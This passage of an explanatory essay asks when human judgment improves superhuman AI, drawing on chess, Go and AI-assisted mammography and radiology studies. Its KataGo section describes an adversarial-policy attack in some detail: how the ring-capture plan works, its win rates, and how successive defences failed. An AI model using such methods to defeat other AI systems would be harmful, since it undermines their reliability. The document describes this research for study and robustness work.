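Correspondence chess is the closest thing to an ongoing test of what people add to engines. Players may use engines freely and, according to The Spectator, can think about a move for days or weeks. Since everyone can run much the same engines, a player who adds something useful should win games.

Few superhuman programs gain from human advice at the top level. The final of the 34th world championship began in December 2024. Tani (2026) told the sport's international federation in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the final's games had finished, all as draws. Some of the unfinished games may still be won, because players can agree to a draw early, while a win may take many more moves.

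An unbroken run of draws may mean that people add nothing to the engines' moves. It may instead mean that their advice improves the moves but can't change the result, because their opponents already play well enough to hold a draw from the normal starting position. Draws have also become more common in games between people. In the 1886 world championship match, 75% of the 20 games had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches.

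The federation has started an event in which games begin from preset, unbalanced openings, as in computer championships. Harvey Williamson, one of the players, welcomed it in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* and expected 99% of the games to have a winner. In another trial, described by readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, a player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1. Both changes make small differences in play easier to see. But to measure how much the humans contribute, organizers would also have to enter engines that play without human help and give them as much time as the people have.

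### What AlphaGo Zero learned without people

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from human games before it practised against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It knew only the rules and started with random moves (Silver et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program explored possible continuations with a tree search, which usually found better moves than the network suggested. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search selected and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

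After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also started from human games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

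These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without human examples. DeepMind never tested AlphaGo Zero with a human partner, so the results don't show whether advice could improve the finished program. Beginners soon learn about ladders, simple chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A program can therefore be much stronger than people overall and still lack knowledge that every club player has.

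### The plan that beat KataGo

KataGo, a free program trained in much the same way, had a gap of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

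The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play better than any human. At 10 million positions a move, which could take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. However, the attacking program lost to human amateurs.

The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it all at once. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned this plan from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the plan against several leading programs.

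KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. If KataGo had asked for a second opinion whenever its confidence was low, it would therefore have asked too late. An amateur who knew about rings could have warned it in time, which could have raised its chance of winning by up to 97 percentage points.

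The value of such a warning depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose 1 opponent in 1,000 uses the plan, KataGo loses 97% of those games, and a person watching would prevent every loss. Having someone watch all 1,000 games would raise KataGo's overall win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Having KataGo ask for help whenever a large ring starts to form would take less of that person's time. But whoever writes that rule must already know that rings are dangerous, and KataGo's confidence does not indicate the danger.

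### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group will survive, a network has to count its liberties, the empty points next to it. The network may do this by passing counts from stone to neighboring stone. This shortcut works in more than 99.9% of cases, but on a ring of stones it can count the same points more than once. Large rings under threat are so rare in normal play that training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

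In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions that people had set up by hand. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program with a slight variation on the same plan.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had practised on more of the hand-made positions. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning plan and the copy learned to stop it. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that relies less on neighbouring points, to see whether KataGo's network design was to blame. The table includes further results from their website, *Adversarial policies in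 Go*.

| Program attacked | Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Hand-made ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on such positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on such positions | 65,536 | 27% |
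| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Research copy of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but worked less well against deeper search.

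Each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against a new variation. Human players find these variations much alike and equally easy to stop. Someone who understands why one ring is in danger can recognize the next, whereas KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes. Wu's explanation is also incomplete, because the vision transformer, a different kind of network, developed the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its habits.

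The defences did increase the resources an attack needs, and the researchers think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness. KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026. The attacks reported here were on versions at least two years old, so the 56% figure may not apply to current ones.

### Human positions in the training data

People have contributed more than ring positions to KataGo's training. *Experimental Neural Nets* describes a set of experimental KataGo networks for which about 5% to 10% of the training data came from practice games that used human games and other outside material. KataGo started some practice games from positions in this material, and in others it looked more deeply at a surprising good move. It still played the games itself, so people chose what it practiced without telling it how to play.

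One aim was to improve KataGo's handling of the flying dagger, a notoriously complicated opening. The developers warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker against older versions of KataGo, because effort had gone into shapes that rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, but they hoped for better results against other opponents. A test that uses only self-play could therefore miss the benefit of human help.

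Wu's team went further with a famous 18th-century Go problem, as Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes. About 70% of the practice games started from the problem, and roughly five sixths of those began partway through a line of play, taken either from earlier human solutions or from lines KataGo itself favored. The team chose these starting points because it wanted KataGo to check the human solutions and was unsure whether the program could learn such an unusual position unaided.

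People can be useful to a superhuman program even if it never asks them about a move. The program is good at finding the best move in positions it has practised, and people can point out positions it would otherwise never reach. This takes less effort than consulting them in every game, because the program can use their help in all later games.

### A grandmaster with two extra stones

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, as reported in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The conditions favored Shin, who started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

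Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points, using the flying dagger to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that he started the third game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5. He therefore gave back about 7 points.

The result suggests that the best human is closer to a fast-playing KataGo than the word "superhuman" implies. But it is poor evidence that Shin could advise KataGo, because he could win just by losing fewer points than his lead. To give useful advice, he would have to find better moves than KataGo's own, and KataGo would need a way to identify them.

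### Can a weaker partner improve a stronger player?

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this with two chess programs. Maia, which learned only from human games, stood in for the human and played like a strong club player. Leela learned only from self-play. When both programs chose the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a "manager" chose between their moves. The team played against Stockfish. The score is the average result per game, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

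The first team had partners of similar strength. Alone, Maia scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35, and choosing between them at random gave a score in between. Using a strong chess engine as the manager raised the score to 0.48, and letting the engine search much further ahead never raised it above about 0.50. The same engine would have scored 0.94 by itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine picked moves that were good for an expert but too difficult for Maia and Leela to follow up.

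The best practical manager was a network that had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in which positions. It scored 0.54, although it saw the board but not the two suggested moves. So knowing the partners mattered more than knowing chess, which fits the centaur players' account. The researchers found no single feature of the board, such as the number of pieces or the pawn structure, that explained the network's choices.

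They then replaced Leela with stronger versions and made the opponent stronger too. Both managers still improved on Leela alone when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither did when the gap was larger.

Even the most unequal teams gained a lot when the manager was an "oracle" that could play out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent. It chose the weaker player's move only occasionally, so the gains came from a few important decisions. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a much weaker partner can still help, but that it is hard to tell when. The oracle result probably overstates how much the partner helps, because anyone who could foresee the rest of the game would gain from having a second move to choose from, even a random one. Maia is also only a stand-in for a person, and a real adviser could explain a suggestion.

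One case where a person might know when to advise the program is a fortress, a defence by the losing side that the other side can never break. An engine that searches a limited number of moves ahead may keep showing a large advantage, while a person can reason that no plan will work. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a 2021 study of fortresses by Hedinn Steingrimsson as evidence that people can solve some problems that defeat superhuman programs.

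Engines have changed a lot since 2021, so the study is weak evidence about today's engines. A wrong evaluation matters only if it leads to a worse move, and an engine that evaluates a drawn fortress as winning will usually still draw. The human's opinion is valuable earlier in the game, when the engine is about to give up a real winning chance for a position it wrongly evaluates as better.

A program can also get a second opinion from another program. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind trained a group of players based on AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and rewarded them for playing in different ways. The group solved twice as many difficult chess puzzles as AlphaZero alone. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the group's strength by about 50 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 57% instead of 50% against a previously equal opponent.

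A second program is fast and cheap, and it can be almost as strong as the first, so asking a human is only worthwhile if the human can add something that the second program can't. But similar programs may make the same mistakes. Ring attacks work against at least five leading Go programs besides KataGo. The attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but this doesn't show that either program would have warned KataGo in time, because they may have played different moves and never reached the dangerous position.

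### Which features of games the analogy needs

Chess and Go have a fixed goal, a known score, full information and unlimited practice, and no human adviser has facts about the game that the program lacks. Some of these features matter more than others to the comparison with a physician or any other decision-maker.

Full information is the feature of chess and Go that the analogy can most easily do without. Poker players can't see each other's cards, yet programs have beaten professionals, and a human adviser who sees the same cards as the program knows no more about the hidden ones. The analogy requires only that the machine have all the information the human has. A doctor who has examined the patient may have information the machine lacks.

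A program can do without human advice only if its goal is settled as well. A Go program's goal is to win, so it never needs to ask its user what to aim for. A machine that is unsure what people want can benefit from asking, however well it predicts the consequences of each choice. The section on the off-switch game covers this case.

Because Go has a known score and allows unlimited practice, AlphaGo Zero could try a move, see how the game ended and try another, millions of times, without human judgment. Another machine might become just as accurate without these advantages by learning from good records of past cases, provided the records show what happened after different choices.

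KataGo had all these advantages and still lost to a plan that amateurs can stop. Its input included every stone in the ring, but its practice games had not trained it to evaluate the ring correctly. The analogy therefore holds only if the machine's training also covers the situations it will meet, including any that an opponent creates on purpose. Where training has left a gap, the machine can be confident and wrong, so its confidence can't show that it no longer needs a human second opinion.

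## Breast screening: replacing the second reader

A radiologist and an AI system reading the same mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, have nearly the same information, though the radiologist may also know that the woman has reported a lump. Most European screening programs already pay for a second opinion on every mammogram from another radiologist. This practice is called double reading, and either radiologist can flag an image. Some programs then recall the woman for more tests, while others first hold a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall her.

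### What the second radiologist adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second, who did not know the first's verdict, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reader therefore found one additional cancer for about every 1,200 readings, with 6.5 false alarms per cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader.

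The second reading costs little. A Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went to the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second added at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 per extra cancer found, not counting the tests on healthy women. But many countries have too few radiologists, and one who reads 50 examinations an hour needs about 24 hours of second readings to find one more cancer.

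Some of those extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers the first reader found. Any method that finds more cancers may also lead to more overdiagnosis.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the method and the results for the first 80,033 women.

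In the AI group, the AI system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they first read the images unaided and then saw marks on the suspicious spots. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

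The developers set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations. In the trial, only 7% of examinations scored 10, but these contained most of the cancers.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |

The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 83,231. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

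The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. They tend to be more aggressive, and their number shows how much screening has missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group's 1.76. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the absolute numbers as 82 and 93.

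A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces them. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did so narrowly.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

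The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates for the whole trial of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With that higher detection rate, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78% even if it had had as many interval cancers as the control group.

Screening thus found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer in the following two years. The other 1.2 were either cancers that would have been found later or overdiagnosis. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks early detection is the more likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds can test this, because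 early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

MASAI changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk images. But it does show that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most women. At least one human still read every woman's images, so the trial did not test screening without a human reader.

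### What the last radiologist adds to the machine

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an image, it went to a consensus meeting. Because all three read every image, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

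The cancer counts in the table come from Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found with the help of AI* (2023). The recalls for the first three rows are approximate because they were calculated from the rates in a meta-analysis by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

| Who read the images | Cancers found | Women recalled | False alarms |
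|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 | 862 | 616 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 |
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 | 1,447 |

One radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, with slightly fewer false alarms. The radiologist and AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but made 694 more recalls, about 680 of them false alarms. That is one extra cancer for every 3,700 readings by the radiologist and 45 extra false alarms. Adding the second radiologist as well found only 8 more cancers, or one for every 6,900 readings.

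If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the example in the first section, the remaining radiologist's false alarms do more harm than finding the 15 cancers does good. If it is 100 times as bad, the radiologist is well worth keeping unless the reading time costs more than the net benefit is worth. The women who attend screening may disagree about the ratio.

The "AI alone" row also makes the AI look better than it would be without people, because radiologists at a consensus meeting still decided which of the women it flagged to recall. Hall (2023) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading* that the three readers together flagged 6,002 women and that the meetings recalled 1,716 of them. If every woman the AI flagged had been recalled, there would have been many more false alarms. The figures therefore support removing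 radiologists from the first reading, but not from the decision to recall.

The consensus meetings may also have favored human readers. A follow-up study of the trial, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, suggests that radiologists gave less weight to a flag from the AI than to one from a colleague. If they dismissed some real cancers that only the AI had flagged, its count of 246 detected cancers is too low. They may also have dismissed more of its false alarms, in which case its recall count is too low as well.

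The hospital switched to one radiologist with AI in June 2023. This leads to more consensus discussions, because the AI and a radiologist disagree more often than two radiologists do. The trial's researchers estimated 100,000 fewer readings and 1,562 more consensus discussions per 100,000 women. Even if each discussion takes five times as long as a reading, the extra discussions use up only 8% of the time saved.

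### Letting the machine choose the cases

In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologist read every image, including those the AI could classify more accurately. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral, in which the AI classifies the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist.

The AI scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show cancer. It classifies examinations that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A "safety net" warns the radiologist if they call a suspicious examination normal. When a score falls between the thresholds, the radiologist decides without seeing the AI's assessment. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds on one set of German mammograms, chose a pair that raised sensitivity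 without lowering specificity, and then tested that pair on other sets.

The AI alone performed worse than the average radiologist on 82,851 examinations from two screening sites that were new to the AI. Decision referral with the same AI performed better than either the AI alone or the average radiologist.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
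| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was better than the radiologists on the cases it was confident about. Across all images, it gave a cancer a higher score than a normal image 95.1% of the time, and among the confident cases this rose to 98.2%. This ability to separate easy cases from hard ones is the discrimination described in the first section. It allowed the AI to handle 63% of examinations by marking them as normal and still improve the results, even though it was worse than the radiologists overall.

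Other pairs of thresholds gave different tradeoffs. One pair automated 74% of examinations and raised sensitivity by only 1.0 point but specificity by 1.8 points. Another automated 45% and raised sensitivity by 4.6 points but lowered specificity by 0.8 points.

The test counted only cancers that double reading had found, so the 89.8% is a share of those cancers, and the AI got no credit for finding any that both radiologists had missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study.

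CoDoC, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, also chooses which cases to refer, but it considers the radiologists' accuracy when setting the thresholds. It is a small program that works with an existing AI tool. As Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs three things for each past case: the tool's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's reading, and the true answer, for instance from a biopsy. It never needs the images, and a few hundred cases are usually enough to train it.

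CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the tool or the clinician is right more often at each level of the tool's confidence. It sends a new case to a clinician only if clinicians did better on past cases with similar scores. Typically, clinicians decide the cases with middling scores, and the tool decides those with higher or lower scores.

This is a simple form of learning to defer. Because CoDoC uses only a score, it treats two images with the same score alike, even if one shows a kind of tumor that radiologists recognize easily. A system that also used the images could learn to send that one to a radiologist and leave the other to the AI, but it would need far more data.

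On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with common clinical practice and missed no cancers that the usual readers had found. In other simulations, where the AI could decide some cases by itself, clinicians had to read only a third of the cases.

### Why old readings are an imperfect test

Leibig's team and the CoDoC researchers both tested their systems on old cases. Whenever a system referred an image, they looked up what a radiologist had written about it years earlier. But that radiologist had read the image in an ordinary stream of mammograms, without knowing that an AI system would later refer it.

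A sensible radiologist would read an image differently if she knew that the AI had given it a high score. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. In ordinary screening, where about 1 woman in 200 has a cancer that screening finds, the shadow raises the probability of cancer to about 5%. Among the MASAI images with a score of 10, where 1 woman in 14 had cancer, the same shadow raises it to 43%. A radiologist who knows that an image scored 10 should therefore be more willing to recall the woman. A replay instead uses the decision the radiologist made in ordinary screening, without knowing the score.

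Lång and colleagues counted on this effect. They showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping this would lead them to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. The effect may matter less for decision referral, because Leibig and colleagues found that cancer was about as common in the referred cases as in the whole population. But a radiologist who reads only the images the AI could not classify confidently may work more slowly, or tire sooner without easier images in between.

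A replay also has to assume how radiologists respond to the machine's other answers. Leibig and colleagues assumed that they would accept every "normal" and every safety-net warning. They note that the results would be better if radiologists corrected the machine's errors. But radiologists may also reject correct warnings, as the follow-up to ScreenTrustCAD suggests they do.

The Dutch figures for a single reader have a similar weakness. Coolen and colleagues point out that the first radiologist knew a colleague would read the same images, and might have read them differently otherwise. A radiologist reading alone might be more careful, so the 82 extra cancers may overstate how many a program would miss without a second reader.

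Results from live use are therefore more informative, and they have been good so far. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening program. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But PRAIM was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

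### Images that no radiologist reads

Low-risk images are the obvious candidates for machine-only reading. If nobody had read the MASAI images with scores of 1 to 7, the AI group would have needed about a third as many readings, and screening would have missed at most 6 of the group's 244 cancers. Readers spent about 100 hours for each of those 6 cancers, four times as long as the second reader in the Netherlands spent for each extra cancer.

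A hospital could make better use of the time spent reading low-risk images by giving images with a score of 8 or 9 a second reading instead. Reading the low-risk images took roughly 600 hours, while a second reading of every image with a score of 8 or 9 would have taken about 130. Those higher-scoring images had 24 times as many cancers per examination as the low-risk ones. MASAI does not show how many more cancers a second reader would have found in them, but with more than six, the switch would have led to more detected cancers and less reading time.

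Several research groups have used old screening records to simulate screening in which no human reads the mammograms that AI scores lowest. The Norwegian figures below come from *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, and the rest from Sossavi and colleagues. In each pair, the first number is for usual care and the second for reading with AI.

| Country and number of examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled |
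|---|---|---|
| Norway, 122,969 | 6.1 → 6.0 | 3.2% → 2.6% |
| Denmark, 114,421 | 6.91 → 6.81 | 2.53% → 2.06% |
| United States, 26,540 | 6.52 → 6.48 | 7.15% → 6.43% |
| Sweden, 14,772 | 8.60 → 8.19 | 3.60% → 2.81% |

All four studies show a small loss of cancers and a larger drop in recalls. The loss ranges from about 1 cancer in 173 in the American records to 6 in 127 in the Swedish ones, which came from three-dimensional mammography. Some loss is almost unavoidable when a system only removes images from the radiologists' workload, because it can't find cancers the radiologists missed. The Danish system could find such cancers because it also automatically recalled the women with the highest scores.

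The cutoff strongly affects how many cancers are missed. In the Norwegian records, clearing mammograms with scores of 1 to 5 would have halved the reading and missed almost no cancers. Clearing all those with scores up to 9 would have missed about 13% of cancers.

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. Screening that used AI to sort the images found as many cancers as double reading, with 11% fewer recalls and 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. The studies of AI sorting include MASAI, in which a person read every image, and most of the others were replays of past examinations. The researchers left out results for AI working alone because they judged that these had no direct counterpart in clinical practice.

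More recent studies have mostly had similar results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. This left about half as many of these cancers for a human to find among the images with lower scores. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

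In an American study of more than 30,000 examinations, women whom the AI cleared were about as likely to be free of cancer as women whom radiologists cleared (Imaging Technology News, 2025). This result is less informative than it sounds because cancer is so rare in screening. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a machine that clears everyone is right 99.4% of the time. The AI also recalled more women than the radiologists did, so it would be a poor choice for deciding whom to recall.

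### Liability, rare cancers and new scanners

One objection to machine-only reading is legal. In MASAI, a radiologist made every final decision, which Lång and colleagues call a practical way to meet established legal requirements, in contrast to the legal and ethical uncertainty of an AI that reads alone. Leibig and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the software fills in a normal report and the radiologist approves it. This gives the hospital a responsible person, but the approval adds no information unless the radiologist studies the images, and studying them would use up most of the time the software saves.

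The legal objection is a reason for hospitals to be cautious, but it isn't evidence that a human reader would improve the result. Ordinary double reading also misses cancers. In MASAI's control group, 93 women had an interval cancer after two radiologists had cleared them. A court may still treat a cancer that nobody looked for differently from one that two people overlooked. Until lawmakers or insurers settle this, not asking for a human opinion carries a legal risk.

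One medical objection is that an AI system may give a rare cancer a low score because it was trained on few examples. KataGo made a similar error when it rated its rings of stones as safe though they were about to be captured. The image would then never reach a radiologist who might recognize the cancer.

There is some reassuring evidence on invasive lobular carcinoma, which is hard to see on mammograms. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* found that an AI system detected 80% of these cancers, compared with 57% to 81% for radiologists in earlier studies. The comparison is loose because the radiologists read different images, and the AI also made 3.9 false marks per mammogram. This cancer is also not especially rare, making up about a tenth of the invasive cancers that the first reader found in the Dutch study. A type that accounts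 for 1 cancer in 200 would have appeared about once among the 244 cancers in MASAI's AI group, so even a very large trial would provide little evidence about it.

The third worry is that a system may fail when the scanner or the population changes. MASAI used one brand of scanner, one AI system and one group of 16 radiologists. Fredrik Strand, who led ScreenTrustCAD, advises hospitals to choose a system that has been tested on their own type of equipment and to keep monitoring it. The thresholds set by Leibig and colleagues still worked at two new sites and on machines from three manufacturers, which partly answers the worry. Their test excluded other manufacturers' machines, which had supplied 12% of the images.

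This problem arose when researchers tested Google's mammography AI in British screening. On 115,973 old mammograms, the AI found 54% of cancers, counting those that appeared in the following years, compared with 44% for the first radiologist. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without using its results in anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the AI's scores were distributed differently on the new images than on the old ones, so the researchers had to reset the threshold.

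Checking a sample of low-risk images by hand would reveal such a change slowly. Suppose a hospital rereads 1,000 of them a month, and the rate of missed cancers doubles from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. After a year, the radiologists would expect to have found about five cancers instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waiting for interval cancers to appear takes up to two years.

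The hospital can detect a problem faster by monitoring the scores themselves. If 10% of images should get a score of 10 and a new scanner changes that to 5%, the hospital can see the change within days, without knowing who has cancer. In MASAI, 7% of images got a score of 10, instead of the intended 10%. This check would catch the effect of a new scanner or a different population, but it would miss a rare tumor that the software scores too low, because a few such images hardly change the distribution.

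## Diagnosis: doctors who see the machine's answer

Most AI tools that American regulators have approved for clinical decisions leave the final decision to a doctor, who sees the machine's prediction first. In principle this is a good arrangement, because the doctor can combine the prediction with everything else they know about the patient. But the patient gets only the combined judgment, so a doctor who combines the two badly can lose what either would have contributed.

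### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The radiologists saw an X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a research model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used no patient histories.

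Most of the radiologists read different patients under each condition. Some read every patient under all four, with at least two weeks between readings, and others read each patient first without the AI's predictions and then with them. The repeated readings let the researchers compare the same radiologist's estimates with and without the AI's prediction.

The main analysis covers two findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. Most such findings have no definitive test, so the researchers relied on five chest specialists who saw the X-ray and the patient's history. They counted a finding as present if the specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

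The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one image with the finding and one without, it gave the image with the finding a higher score 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its prediction with a radiologist's own estimate would have raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's prediction lacked.

Seeing the history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdict on average. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to their distance from the verdict, with or without the history, although their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions. The radiologists also worked about 4% more slowly with the AI.

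### Why the AI's help cancelled out

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates. It expresses each probability as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence can simply be added:

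new log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds).

A radiologist who reasoned correctly would set both weights to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction added to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists' weight on the AI's prediction (b) was 0.26 and their weight on their own reading (d) was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, an error called correlation neglect.

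Giving the AI's answer too little weight could not by itself have made any radiologist worse off, because moving part of the way in the right direction is still an improvement. The harm came from ignoring the overlap, which can move the estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose a finding appears on 20% of X-rays, and a radiologist looking at one image puts the probability at 50%. The AI gives 30%. The AI normally gives a higher score to images that worry a radiologist this much, so its 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent, with the weights above, instead raises the estimate to about 53%, because 30% is above the usual rate of 20%.

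The researchers grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap should affect each one. The error in the table is the gap between the stated probability and the panel's verdict (0 or 1). It averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

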